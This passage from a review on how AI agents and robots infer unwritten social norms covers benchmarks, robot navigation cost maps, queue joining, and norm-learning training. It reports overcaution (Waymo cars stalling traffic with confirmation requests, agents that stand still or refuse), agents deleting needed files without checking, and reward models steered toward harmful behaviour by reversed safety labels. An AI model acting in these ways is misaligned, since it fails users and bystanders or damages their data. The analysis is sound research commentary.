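Sometimes an agent can't ask at all. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026), in *Implicit Intelligence*, released in February 2026, test whether agents can then work out what a user expects by looking around. The agent receives a simple request on a simulated iPhone and can inspect apps and settings before it acts. The 205 scenarios are of four types:

- implicit reasoning (70 scenarios), such as letting emergency contacts through when the user asks for silence during a medical appointment;
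- catastrophic risk (56), such as checking for backups before deleting files;
- privacy and security (46), such as removing internal comments before forwarding emails to a supplier;
- accessibility (33), such as using larger text for a user with poor eyesight.

An agent passes a scenario only if it meets every criterion, usually three to five per scenario. The best of the 16 models in February, GPT-5.2-pro, passed 48.3% of scenarios, though it met an average of 72.7% of the criteria per scenario. Claude Opus 4.6 leads Labelbox's *Implicit intelligence* leaderboard, last updated on 10 March 2026, with 53.2%.

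These rates don't measure how often an agent would fail in ordinary use, because the researchers kept only scenarios that at least one leading model failed and at least one passed. Many of the requirements also concern the user's own interests rather than a group's norms. The privacy scenarios are the closest to norms, since they often protect other people.

In one scenario, a user asks the agent to delete old interview recordings. Four are past the retention limit, but two of those are needed for unfinished tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 Pro deleted all four, while the generally weaker Gemini 3 Flash checked the user's reminders and kept those two. Checking takes almost no effort and deletion may be permanent, so an agent should check even if it thinks a problem is unlikely.

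### Too much caution

An agent that infers too many norms also fails the people around it. It may leave its errand undone, as Gemini 3 Pro did more often in NormAct once it had a description of the scene, or it may follow rules that nobody holds, as the newcomer in the orchard did.

Hesitation can also get in other people's way. On 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its driverless cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation first. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requests came in at once that a backlog formed, and the delays added to the congestion. Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) reports that the cars froze and caused traffic jams.

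The cars were unsure about a traffic rule rather than an unwritten norm, but the same lesson applies to norms. Waymo had introduced the checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. Checks that are manageable for one car become a burden when hundreds of cars request them for the same reason. Waymo's remedy was to send the cars information about the power cut, which removes the cause of the uncertainty.

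The café calculation can include these losses. The figure of 1 for waiting covers only the robot's own delay. Suppose the robot stops in the doorway to decide and holds up five people, each of whom also loses 1. The total loss from hesitating is then 6, and if there is nobody to ask, going ahead is better at any probability below 0.6. A designer who counts only the risk of giving offence will build a robot that hesitates too often.

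Refusing to act isn't always cautious either. *LUDIUS* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated household test. In one episode, a young child mistakes a cup of wine for juice and asks the robot for it. Refusing leaves the cup within the child's reach, so the robot passes only if it also moves the cup away.

Less evidence exists about how quickly people tire of being asked questions. Ayub and Wagner limited Pepper to three questions per place because they expected more to be annoying, but describe the limit as arbitrary. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues set the penalty for a message by its length. Neither the limit nor the penalty is based on measurements of how people react.

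People may even enjoy being asked. In a field study, *Peek into the `White-Box'* (2025), passers-by helped an unsure robot 29 times, and 27 of those times they looked through a peephole to read what it was unsure about. Some laughed and called it cute, and four people cleared its path. Most of those interviewed had enjoyed the encounter. But these people had chosen to stop for an unfamiliar robot. A barista who has to answer the same question from every delivery robot every morning would probably mind much more.

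## Moving among people: personal space, queues and noise

A robot that has decided to respect a norm still has to plan a path that follows it. A common tool is a cost map, a grid over the floor that gives each square a number for how bad it would be for the robot to be there. A planner then looks for the route with the lowest total. The map marks walls as impassable. To represent a norm, it gives higher numbers to squares that the robot could physically cross but shouldn't, such as the gap between two people in a queue.

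### Personal space

In 1966 the anthropologist Edward Hall divided the space around a person into four zones, which the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science matches to kinds of relationship. In metres, Hall's zones are roughly:

| Zone | Distance | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| Intimate | up to 0.45 | Touching |
| Personal | 0.45 to 1.2 | Family and friends |
| Social | 1.2 to 3.6 | Acquaintances and strangers |
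| Public | beyond 3.6 | Public speaking |

A robot can't apply these figures directly in the office corridor, which is too narrow for it to stay 1.2 metres from a stranger. Hall was describing how people stand when they interact, and people put up with much less space when they pass each other.

The distances also vary between countries. Sorokowska, Sorokowski and colleagues (2017), in *Preferred Interpersonal Distances*, collected preferences from 8,943 people in 42 countries. According to MinnPost's *How we define 'personal space' varies from person to person* (2017), Romanians wanted the most distance from strangers but were among those willing to stand closest to people they knew well. A designer therefore can't give each country a single "closeness" setting. Women and older people tended to prefer more distance, and *Preferred Interpersonal Distances* links some of the remaining variation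 to local temperature.

As the British Psychological Society points out, these are distances people think they would prefer, and nobody measured where they actually stood. Preferences also changed during the COVID-19 pandemic. In two international surveys with nearly 14,000 responses, preferred distances were 54% larger in mid-2021 than two years before the pandemic began.

### Two paths down a corridor

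People usually need more room in front of them than behind, because they are about to walk into it. A designer can express this with a bell-shaped cost that stretches further forwards than backwards. Let x be how far the robot is ahead of the person, in metres, with negative values behind, and let y be how far it is to one side:

$$c(x,y) = 10\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{x^2}{2\sigma_x^2}-\frac{y^2}{2\sigma_y^2}\right)$$

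The two σ values set how quickly the cost falls with distance. In this illustration, $\sigma_x$ is 1.5 in front of the person and 0.75 behind, and $\sigma_y$ is 0.5. A robot one metre directly ahead of the person has a cost of 8.0, compared with 4.1 for a robot one metre directly behind.

Suppose the robot carrying the parcel meets someone coming the other way. To get past, it has to move 0.8 metres to the side. It can do this early or late:

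| Distance ahead of the person | Early: sideways shift | Early: cost | Late: sideways shift | Late: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m | 0 m | 0.29 | 0 m | 0.29 |
| 3 m | 0.4 m | 0.98 | 0 m | 1.35 |
| 2 m | 0.8 m | 1.14 | 0 m | 4.11 |
| 1 m | 0.8 m | 2.23 | 0.4 m | 5.81 |
| 0 m | 0.8 m | 2.78 | 0.8 m | 2.78 |
| 1 m behind | 0.8 m | 1.14 | 0.8 m | 1.14 |
| Total | | 8.56 | | 15.48 |

The two paths are equally long and pass the person at the same distance, so a planner that only minimised length and avoided collisions would rate them equally. The personal-space penalty makes the late swerve almost twice as bad. *A Protocol for Validating Social Navigation Policies* (2022) likewise says a robot in this situation should yield early, to avoid intimidating the person.

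The function is the same on the left and the right, so the local convention about which side to pass on needs a separate term. *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (2023) notes that identifying and following such conventions helps prevent conflicts. If each row of the table spent on the wrong side adds 1, the total for moving early to the wrong side is 13.56, which is still less than the total for moving late to the correct side. With a penalty above about 1.4 per row, the order reverses. The local convention alone doesn't determine the size of the penalty, so somebody has to choose it.

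Distance also misses some of what bothers people. *Would You Mind Me if I Pass by You?* (2022) describes a robot that can move in any direction and tends to wobble slightly as it drives. In a narrow space, sideways movements of 5 centimetres could make people feel pressured, because they couldn't predict what the robot would do next. In the table, a 5-centimetre wobble to either side at one metre ahead would raise the average cost only from 2.23 to 2.24, so a planner using this function would not treat it as a problem.

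### The space that belongs to a group

Two friends chatting in the café also have a claim to the floor between them. The researcher Adam Kendon called such arrangements F-formations. People stand in a ring facing a shared inner space, the o-space, to which each has equal access. Outsiders normally walk around the whole group.

A personal-space cost captures part of this, though it wasn't designed to. If two people face each other three metres apart, the midpoint has a cost of 12.1 under the function above. If they stand back to back, the cost is only 2.7, so the robot would rightly prefer to pass between strangers who are ignoring each other. But if someone looks at a painting from four metres away, walking past one metre from the painting has a cost of 1.4, even though it blocks the view. A robot needs to represent the group, or the person and the thing they are looking at, as a unit.

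Robots detect groups mostly from where people stand and which way their bodies face. *Walking with Robots* (Brown, Pelikan and Broth, 2026) reviews earlier work in which detecting a standing group required tracking the lower body, because people often turn their heads away from a conversation without leaving it. It also cites a finding that people prefer a robot to approach from the side rather than head-on.

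A robot joining a group has to find a suitable place to stand as well as avoid the middle. *Detecting socially interacting groups using f-formation* (2021) lists the new formation that each arrangement becomes when somebody joins. One simple method is to fit a circle through the members and take a free place on it. Without a method like this, a robot told to go to a group may head for its centre. The conventional planner in *Socially-Aware Navigation* (2019) did this and squeezed in between two of three people.

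### Finding the end of a queue

In one of the oldest demonstrations in this field, *A Social Robot that Stands in Line*, Nakauchi and Simmons (2000) built a robot that could stand in line to buy a cup of coffee. They measured how much personal space people keep in a line, used this to model what a line looks like, and had the robot recognise lines with stereo vision, which judges depth from two cameras.

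A later method needs only people's positions. *Towards a Unified Planner For Socially-Aware Navigation* (2018) proposes fitting a straight line through everyone in view, then choosing a point on it behind the last person. This works if everyone in view is queueing. Suppose five customers stand one metre apart in a straight line and the man studying the menu stands one metre to the side of the fifth. An ordinary least-squares fit through all six people puts the robot one metre behind the last customer and half a metre to the side, where the next person to arrive may not be able to tell whether it is queueing.

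*Learning Social Cost Functions for Human-Aware Path Planning* (2024) trains a neural network to add the norm of queuing to a robot's map. The network learns from artificial queues of varying length, spacing and straightness. It places a U-shaped barrier around each queue, leaving a narrow corridor behind the last person as the only way to the counter. An ordinary path planner then makes the robot wait its turn, because every other route is blocked.

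All these methods assume that the robot has already picked out the right people. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should I Join?*, handle both steps. Their robot receives an instruction such as "Join the queue at the coffee stall", a colour image and a depth map. It then works as follows:

- It detects the people and places them on a map seen from above.
- It repeatedly splits the crowd into clusters and keeps the clusters as candidate groups. Checking every possible group would be slow, since 12 people can form 4,083 groups of two or more.
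- A vision-language model, which relates pictures to text, scores how well each candidate fits the instruction.
- A second network, trained on 10,000 simulated scenes, predicts the best position and direction for joining that group.

The test used 42 scenes of queues, conversations and audiences. In a queue, a correct answer had to place the agent 0.5 to 1.2 metres from the last person, facing within 30 degrees of the queue's direction.

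| | Correct position | Correct direction | Both | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues' system | 90.5% | 96.7% | 89.8% | 1.1 s |
| GPT-5.5, with worked examples | 61.2% | 91.4% | 59.8% | 49 s |
| Gemini 3 Flash, with worked examples | 56.7% | 88.6% | 53.6% | 28 s |
| GPT-5.5, without examples | 50.2% | 83.3% | 46.0% | 38 s |
| Hand-written rules, told who is in the group | 71.4% | 83.3% | 64.3% | – |

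GPT-5.5 identified the group's members at least as well as the specialised system, scoring 0.83 against 0.81, where 1 is perfect. It also usually chose the right direction to face. It was weakest at working out where to stand, which may help explain why models in NormAct did badly in the queue task even when given the rule.

The comparison somewhat favours the specialised system, because the simulated training scenes and the scoring rules use the same catalogue of formations. As a separate check, the researchers asked 15 people to click where they would join, and the system's predictions matched the clicks better than any other model's.

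On a real four-legged robot, the system succeeded in four of five trials with a still queue, and in four of five when another person joined as the robot approached. It can fail when one customer leaves a big gap. In one scene, someone stood at twice the usual spacing, and the system left the correct group off its list of candidates. The instruction also mentions the queue, which an ordinary request for coffee would not.

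### Quiet places

In the quiet carriage, a robot has to limit its noise as well as keep its distance. According to *ANAVI* (2024), robot vacuum cleaners can be as loud as 70 decibels. In open space, sound drops by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles:

$$L(r) = L(1) - 20\log_{10} r$$

Here L(r) is the sound level r metres from the source. If a machine produces 70 decibels at one metre, the level is 64 decibels for a reader two metres away and 52 decibels for a reader eight metres away.

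This formula is unreliable indoors, because walls reflect sound and furniture absorbs it. ANAVI therefore trains a model to predict how loud a sound made at the robot's position will be for a listener elsewhere in the building, given the listener's distance and direction and what the robot can see around it. The planner then penalizes each route according to its predicted noise. In a library, the robot might take a longer route behind the shelves.

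There may be only one way through a train carriage, so the robot can only change its speed or wait. Going slower is not always better. Suppose halving the speed makes the robot 6 decibels quieter, cutting its sound power to a quarter. The trip takes twice as long, so passengers receive half as much sound energy in total but hear the robot for twice the time. An acoustic model can't determine which they would prefer, because that depends on the norm. Acoustic predictions would also help the traveller's assistant, which needs to speak loudly enough for its user to hear but too quietly for the next row to hear.

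How much noise a robot makes depends partly on its body. *Sound Matters* (2024) reports that people noticed a four-legged robot from further away than a wheeled one, and noticed both more easily in quiet surroundings. A wheeled robot therefore suits the carriage better. *Minimizing Acoustic Noise* (2025) describes work on making four-legged robots walk more quietly indoors. But a robot can also be too quiet, because in the office corridor the sound of its motors may be the only warning somebody gets before it comes round the corner.

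### Written costs, demonstrations and models that judge the scene

The corridor function is a hand-written cost. *Grounding Robot Navigation in Self-Defense Law* (2023) describes COMPANION, a well-known system of this kind that encodes personal space and moving to the right when someone approaches. A designer can read such a system, see why it chose a path and correct it, but the system contains only the norms that somebody thought of.

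Agents can also learn unwritten norms from demonstrations. SCAND, a dataset that Haresh Karnan and colleagues released in 2022, records people steering two robots by remote control for 8.7 hours through crowds on a university campus. Because these people were driving robots instead of walking, the gaps they left suit a robot's size and brakes, which avoids the problem with learning from pedestrians that Qadri and colleagues' result raises. But a campus is only one kind of place, and a robot may learn little from SCAND about joining people, as opposed to getting past them. OmniVLA, a navigation model trained on SCAND, joined the queue in only 3 of 10 trials on Fang and colleagues' robot and collided with something in 5.

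Learning seems to work well for getting robots past people. *Social robot navigation*, a review of the field by Alyassi, Cadena and colleagues (2025), found that many learned methods beat hand-built models in situations that require coordination, such as doorways. Systems that plan directly from raw sensor data did particularly well. The review still calls for better prediction of how people will move and more realistic simulated crowds.

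A third approach is to ask a vision-language model what is going on. Munje, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *SocialNav-SUB*, tested how well such models understand 60 crowded scenes from SCAND. Each scene lasts 2.5 seconds and contains between six and seven people on average. The 4,968 multiple-choice questions cover where people are, how they move, and whether and how they and the robot affect each other. At least five people answered the questions for each scene. The score is the probability that a model's answer matches that of a randomly chosen person:

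| | All | Position | Movement | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common human answer | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Hand-written rules | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| o4-mini | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Average person | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.47 |

People disagreed so often that no method could score above 0.74. Munje and colleagues conclude that the models are not ready for this job, since even the best did worse than simple rules applied to people's tracked positions. That comparison between methods is fair, but o4-mini also agreed with people slightly more often than people agreed with each other, so its score is not evidence that it understands these scenes worse than an ordinary online participant.

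These models are old now, but Fang and colleagues' results suggest that newer ones still have trouble with distances and are slow. Gemini 3 Flash took 28 seconds to answer, long enough for someone walking at a normal pace to cover more than 35 metres and leave the corridor.

Recent systems therefore don't let the vision-language model steer the robot directly. In Liao, Lan and colleagues' *G2-Nav* (2026), the model assesses the people and walkable areas in view, and the system writes these assessments into a cost map for an ordinary planner. In Fang, Xiao and colleagues' *From Obstacles to Etiquette* (2026), a geometric planner proposes several collision-free paths and a small specialised model picks the most considerate one. Across four kinds of encounter, their robot spent less time in people's personal space than the alternatives did and never entered a group's shared space. *Vision-Language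 Models for Deployable Social Robot Navigation* (2026) sorts the whole field into five designs by how the model connects to the rest of the robot.

Dividing the work this way makes sense because the two parts have different strengths. The planner can measure the 90-centimetre gap between two people, and the model may recognise that they are having an argument. But the model can choose only among the proposed paths, so if they all go through the queue, the best it can do is pick the least rude one.

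### Do people expect the same manners from a robot?

So far the robot has copied human norms, on the assumption that people want it to. *Grounding Robot Navigation in Self-Defense Law* warns that this assumption needs more research, since people react differently to a violation depending on whether a human or a robot commits it. The robot's size probably matters too. *What are Social Norms for Low-speed Autonomous Vehicle Navigation in Crowded Environments?* (2025) surveyed people about a driverless cart partly because they may expect it to behave differently from a small robot.

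Queue-jumping is the best-studied case. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Hey, Robot! Don't Cut in Line*, had 30 people in South Korea wait for a lift that could hold either them or a delivery robot. They rated the robot's behaviour from 1 to 7:

| | Robot cuts in | Robot arrives first but yields | Person arrives first and boards first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | 4.10 | 5.20 | 5.31 |
| Sociability | 3.46 | 4.84 | 5.00 |
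| Speed of boarding | 3.07 | 4.94 | 5.51 |

Kim and colleagues infer that bystanders want the robot to keep to the order of arrival and don't need it to give way. The design can't support this inference, because participants got the lift in both of the conditions they liked and lost it in the one they disliked. They may simply have wanted to go first. To test this, the study would have needed a condition in which the robot arrived first and boarded first.

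The same people also rated the service as customers, watching the delivery through an app. These ratings did not reliably differ according to whether the robot cut in, yielded or kept its place. The paper nevertheless concludes that people in both roles expect robots not to cut in. The customer ratings suggest instead that people may not much mind queue-jumping when it is done on their behalf. If so, a company that relied only on customer ratings would have little reason to stop it.

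People are more willing to let a robot go first when it asks. Babel, Welsch and colleagues (2024), in *A Robot Jumping the Queue*, showed 335 people videos of a humanoid delivery robot competing with them for a small lift. When the robot said nothing, between 34% and 48% of each group said they would let it go first. When it asked and explained that the food was getting cold, between 50% and 83% did. Everyone saw the silent version first, so part of the rise could come from familiarity. People accepted the robot less if it gave an order instead of making a polite request, or if it then went first. A polite request worked best on people who had been told beforehand that the robot would not always give way.

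People may also be more generous when they remember who is waiting for the delivery. In *The Human Behind the Robot* (Babel, Hock and colleagues, 2024), participants gave a robot more priority when they could see the person it represented. That fits the café, where the robot holds its user's place in the queue. Making it wait behind everyone would penalise the user for sending a robot.

The usual convention between pedestrians is that both adjust, but *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By* (2026) reports that pedestrians consistently gave way to delivery robots, which rarely moved aside for anyone. The robots honked or played a recorded request to pass. *Is Robot Labor Labor?* (2026) adds that they steered silently around dogs, signs and boxes but honked at people, and calls the result "robot privilege".

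People may step aside for a robot without approving of it, so a robot that learns norms from what people do can learn the wrong one. A delivery robot that sounds a horn at pedestrians, for example, would record them clearing the way thousands of times. If it were trained on those recordings, it could infer that robots go first, even though its horn had made people move.

### The cleaning robots at the airport

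Brown, Pelikan and Broth filmed six hours of two robot cleaning systems at work in a large European airport. In one scene, a robot drives into the queue at a café. It can detect obstacles and stop before it hits them, but it behaves no differently towards a line of customers than towards any other group of obstacles.

In another scene, eight people, several with luggage, are waiting outside a busy toilet or going in. The robot goes back and forth about a metre from the doors. It heads for the space between a couple and their bags, and they have to snatch the bags out of its way. Then it stops right in front of the entrance. The toilet door is an obvious norm cue for a human newcomer, who can tell from it why people are standing there and which patch of floor they need kept clear. A suitcase on its own looks like an obstacle, and only its owner's position shows that the gap between them is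 taken.

The robots also stopped abruptly, which could leave passengers unsure whether to go or wait. Brown and colleagues call this the halting problem, and it affects driverless cars too. Stopping is safe for the robot, but in the office corridor it can be the least helpful move because it doesn't show the other person which side to take.

The recordings don't show how often such problems happen, because the researchers looked specifically for problems they could learn from. They stress that nobody designed these robots for social situations, and that by ordinary standards the robots did their job. The robots mostly avoided collisions, the delays were short, and the airport considered them a success. But that success depended partly on passengers, who moved themselves and their bags out of the way, and on cleaners, who had to supervise the robots and sort out problems.

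The people waiting at the toilet door stared at the robot, but staring had no effect on it.

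## Training agents to infer norms

A designer could train the airport robot to keep clear of toilet doors, but it would still ignore people's stares everywhere else. The designer could instead train it to work out from people's reactions what it is doing wrong. That is harder, but it would also help with norms that nobody thought to include in its training.

In *Robby is Not a Robber (anymore)* (Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti, 2019), a programmer writes a norm such as "a buyer must pay with cash" into the system, which rewards a learning robot for behaviour that fulfils it. Because the norm refers to roles, it also works in another shop with different buyers and goods. But the robot does not learn to find norms itself. Such training can also go out of date, as written collections can. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* points out that agents trained on children's stories may pick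 up parenting norms that are now out of fashion.

A better score on a test of norms could come from either kind of training. To show that an agent has become better at inferring norms, the test needs norms that did not appear in training and that the agent could not guess. An agent that infers norms should do worse when the tester hides other people's reactions, and its beliefs about the norm should change when it sees somebody else told off. It also helps to test the same agent after stating the norm. If training raises its scores equally with and without the statement, the agent may only have become better at carrying out the task.

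### Fine-tuning a small model in NormGym

Li and colleagues tried to train the second ability in Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct, a model with 4 billion parameters that accepts pictures as well as text. They used 33 of NormGym's 50 arbitrary norms for training and kept 17 for testing. There were four training tasks:

- norm selection, in which the model reads the record of an episode and picks the norm from a list;
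- compliant action, in which it chooses the next move and earns a reward if the move is efficient and permitted;
- norm judgement, in which it predicts whether another agent's proposed move breaks the norm;
- action and judgement, an equal mixture of the previous two.

The simulator contains the true norm, so it could grade every answer automatically. Each run used about 51,000 answers. The researchers then tested each model twice on the 17 new norms, once on the exercise it had practised and once in the full NormGym test, where it had to gather the evidence itself.

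| Training task | Accuracy on the exercise, before and after | Goals completed in the full test | Joint success in the full test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 23.5% | 0.0% |
| Norm selection | 16.6% → 47.0% | 33.3% | 3.9% |
| Compliant action | 26.0% → 55.7% | 43.1% | 2.0% |
| Norm judgement | 53.4% → 79.9% | 23.5% | 0.0% |
| Action and judgement | 39.7% → 70.2% | 44.1% | 13.7% |

The model improved a great deal at every exercise, even for norms it had not encountered before, but little of this improvement carried over to the full test. The best result was success in 7 of 51 episodes (13.7%). Three episodes test each norm using the same learned hypothesis, so the seven successes could come from as few as three norms. Each condition also had only one training run per family of norms. Combining action with judgement may be better than either alone, but these results are weak evidence for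 it.

Some of the gain may come from imitation rather than these exercises. Before three of the four runs, the model learned to imitate successful episodes that language models had played. The exception was norm judgement, whose full-test scores didn't change. Li and colleagues give no full-test score for the model after imitation alone, so it's unclear how much imitation contributed. They also give no score for the trained model when it is told the norm.

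The 17 test norms closely resembled the training norms because the researchers drew both from each family. For example, the model practised with a ban on moving on turns divisible by three, and its test included a ban on moving on turns that leave a remainder of one when divided by three. Doing well on this test would show that the model can handle variations of norms it has practised. A stricter test would keep a whole family, such as all the queue shapes, out of training and use it only for testing.

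### Why the model's beliefs hardly changed

After training, the model still barely revised its hypothesis when it saw others follow the norm or get penalised for breaking it. Even when it was penalised itself, it revised the hypothesis only modestly. Li and colleagues do not establish why, but the rewards are a likely explanation.

The compliant-action exercise scored the model on its move and added a small bonus for writing down any belief about the norm, right or wrong. The other exercises rewarded choosing from a list or judging somebody's move, neither of which requires the model to revise its own hypothesis. Training therefore improved the model's choices without directly improving the written hypothesis that those choices depend on in the full test.

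Each exercise was also a single step that gave the model the history so far and graded its answer immediately, so nothing rewarded the model for recording an observation that would become useful fifty steps later. A designer could test this explanation by rewarding the model's hypothesis, for instance according to how well it predicts the next penalty.

### Learning from penalties by trial and error

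Before language models, researchers mostly studied learning from sanctions with reinforcement learning in simulated groups. In a 2022 study of arbitrary norms by Raphael Köster and colleagues, agents foraged for berries, including one whose poison took effect only later. They learned to avoid the poisonous berry better when other agents punished them for eating it, because the punishment was immediate. Adding a ban on a harmless berry helped further because it gave agents more practice at punishing.

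In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) let agents see every punishment in their group. Each agent had a classifier that learned from these punishments to label behaviour as approved or disapproved. Each also had a built-in motive to punish as the group did. Norms then emerged in the group. A newcomer could use a similar classifier to infer a group's existing norms, though these agents developed theirs together.

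NormGym's reinforcement-learning baselines show how expensive trial and error can be. Li and colleagues trained a separate deep Q-network for each norm. Such a network starts with no knowledge and learns how much reward to expect from each move. Each network had a million steps of experience, 5,000 times as many as the language models, and the researchers tried two designs in the familiar layout:

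| | Goals completed | Joint success |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network, no penalties | 100.0% | 6.7% |
| Plain network, with penalties | 10.7% | 8.0% |
| Convolutional network, no penalties | 98.3% | 8.7% |
| Convolutional network, with penalties | 16.0% | 12.7% |

The "no penalties" networks, which lost no reward for violations or collisions, learned the errand almost perfectly. The networks trained with penalties seem to have learned mainly to stand still. They waited on about 55% of steps, and in a fifth of episodes they waited throughout. Extra rewards for getting closer to the goal made them finish more often but did not consistently raise joint success. In unfamiliar layouts, both designs scored 2%.

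These networks were simple and had one training run per norm, so a better algorithm might do much better. But even a perfect score would have shown only that a network had stored its norm, since it trained on only that norm and could not learn during the test.

Bayesian inference needs far less experience than trial and error. The newcomer in Oldenburg and Tan's orchard watched for 300 steps, which is five minutes at one step per second. At that rate, a million steps take more than eleven days. The newcomer needed so few steps because its designers gave it advantages that a café robot would lack. But the robot can't spend eleven days making mistakes around customers, so any trial and error on that scale would have to happen in simulation.

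### A small model that names the norm

Zhao and colleagues trained a narrower system for NormAct. NormPredictor (called NormPerceptor in the first version of the paper) is a 2-billion-parameter model that takes a scene as input and generates a short hint about the relevant norm. A larger model, Gemini 3 Pro, uses the hint to plan the actions.

The training set had 1,100 computer-generated pictures, 100 for each of the eleven tasks. The researchers gave GPT-5.4 the norm and had it write a two-sentence description of each picture, and people screened the results. In one description, two people are talking while a third stands alone by a railing, and the conclusion is that a lost visitor should wait or ask the third person for directions.

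In the 550 test scenes, 67.3% of NormPredictor's hints identified the right norm without adding any misleading advice. With the hints, Gemini's compliance rose from 21.6% to 50.2% and its joint success from 19.5% to 46.0%. But good hints and good results often did not go together:

| Task | Correct hints | Joint success with the hints |
|---|---|---|
| Letting an elderly companion sit first | 100% | 74% |
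| Staying out of a friend's bedroom | 94% | 16% |
| Asking for directions without interrupting | 50% | 74% |
| Waiting in a queue | 34% | 18% |

Across all eleven tasks, the correlation between the two columns is only about 0.2. In the bedroom task, Gemini nearly always had the right norm but usually failed to combine it with finding the ball. In the queue task, the hint itself was usually wrong.

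NormPredictor might have inferred the norm from the goal alone, since a goal such as fetching a parcel from a busy pickup point already suggests a queue. To test this, the researchers gave NormPredictor the goal without the picture, while Gemini still saw the whole scene. Compliance fell from 50.2% to 36.7%, and joint success fell to 15.8%, lower than with no hint. Gemini followed the norm but failed the task in 20.9% of scenes, up from 4.2%.

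The picture clearly matters, but probably less than this test suggests. NormPredictor's training examples contained pictures but no goals, so a goal without a picture was unlike anything it had trained on. Some of the drop in performance may come from that mismatch rather than from the missing picture. Training a second version on goals alone would give a fairer comparison.

NormPredictor's training pictures cover the same eleven tasks as the test, so the model learned to recognise familiar norms in new scenes. This is useful because planners often fail to apply norms they have learned, but it isn't evidence that the model could identify the norms of a task it wasn't trained on.

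### Can preference training make a model less adaptable?

Developers usually train chat assistants on people's preferences. Raters compare pairs of replies, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the developers adjust the assistant to earn more reward. According to *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026), most such systems use a single reward model trained on everyone's preferences together. If raters generally like one style of politeness, the assistant may learn to use it everywhere.

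The standard formula for this kind of training shows how that could happen. Let A and B be two possible replies:

$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \frac{\pi_0(A)}{\pi_0(B)}\; e^{\beta\,(r_A - r_B)}$$

Here π₀ and π are the probabilities before and after training, $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the rewards, and β sets how strongly training favours reward over staying close to the original model.

One of the group chats in LoSoNA responds to bad news with practical questions and no sympathy. Suppose that, after reading the chat, the original model considers a practical reply 20 times as likely as a sympathetic one. The raters never saw a group like this, so the sympathetic reply earns 1 more point of reward. With β = 1, the practical reply is still about 7 times as likely. With β = 5, the sympathetic reply is about 7 times as likely, and the evidence in the chat no longer decides the matter. (These numbers are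 illustrative.)

Training with the same formula would teach the assistant to adapt to a group if raters saw the whole chat and preferred the reply that suited that group.

In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained versions of three models towards one side of a cultural disagreement, such as individualism against collectivism, using questions about everyday decisions. As training went on, the models increasingly favoured that side by default. They also became worse at answering from the other side when told to, including on work and family questions, which the researchers had kept out of training. This happened when the models learned to imitate chosen answers and also with two common forms of preference training.

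Usually the models could also no longer recognise which answer fitted the other side. When the researchers trained one model, Llama-3.1, on recognition questions, both recognition and instruction-following rose from near zero to over 90%, while its default answers stayed largely the same. An assistant might therefore keep a polite default and still adapt, if its training includes examples of other manners.

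The experiment was deliberately extreme, since every label favoured one side in most runs. The models also started out easy to steer, including GPT-4.1 mini, a finished chat model whose ordinary training had evidently not made it hard to steer. On the other hand, Dierking and colleagues stated the desired perspective outright, and a model that can't follow a perspective it is given is unlikely to infer one.

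*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing unstated norms because its models had to learn from examples. In one task, a model predicts a person's answers to a values survey from that person's earlier answers. The researchers compared three models before and after their developers' usual instruction training. After training, accuracy on such tasks fell significantly in 35 of 76 comparisons and rose in 7. On tests of general ability, it rose in 8 of 24 comparisons and fell in 2.

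Some of these losses were small. Accuracy on the survey task dropped by 0.5 to 2.2 percentage points. Instruction training also includes much more than preference training, so the comparison can't show which part caused the losses.

Reinforcement learning can also make models more adaptable when it rewards adaptability. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (2025) describes training Llama 3.1-8B to rewrite texts at a requested level of formality and reading difficulty. After training, the model's rewrites matched the request about as closely as the best of 128 attempts had before training, but they still had unwanted side effects.

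None of these experiments measures politeness. The models in SCENE complied far more often in informal groups than in formal ones, which may be due to preference training or to their pretraining data. Running SCENE or LoSoNA on the same model before and after preference training could show which.

### Training models to adapt

Sorensen and colleagues' own remedy is to train a model on examples from many sources, including the answers of thousands of individuals. The model sees a description and some examples in random order, and learns to predict each example from those before it. It can't do well by memorising one typical person, so it has to use the examples. On new tasks, its accuracy matched or beat that of the original model in 13 of 15 comparisons. A version for norms could treat each group as a separate source, but it would need records from a great many groups.

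Other proposals make preferences adjustable. *Configurable Preference Tuning with Rubric-Guided Synthetic Data* (2025) describes a model that changes its manner according to written directives, so it does not help when the norm is unwritten. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* proposes inferring the reward from a few examples of what people choose. It finds that the choices alone do not provide enough information, but that adding how long people take to choose provides the rest.

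*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) reports that examples with reversed safety labels could make an adjustable reward model prefer harmful behaviour. A group with an unjust norm could accidentally steer an agent the same way, so some limits have to stay fixed regardless of local examples.

### What a research agenda asks for

The 2026 research agenda by Gillian Hadfield and colleagues lists five abilities that normatively competent agents should acquire. The agenda leaves the training data mostly open, but the experiments above suggest what each ability would need:

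| Ability | What training it would need |
|---|---|
| Detecting sanctions and tracing them to their cause | Recordings of real reactions, including complaints and people quietly staying away, with the causes labelled |
| Predicting how a group would judge an action before taking it | A simulator, or people willing to judge actions that nobody has tried |
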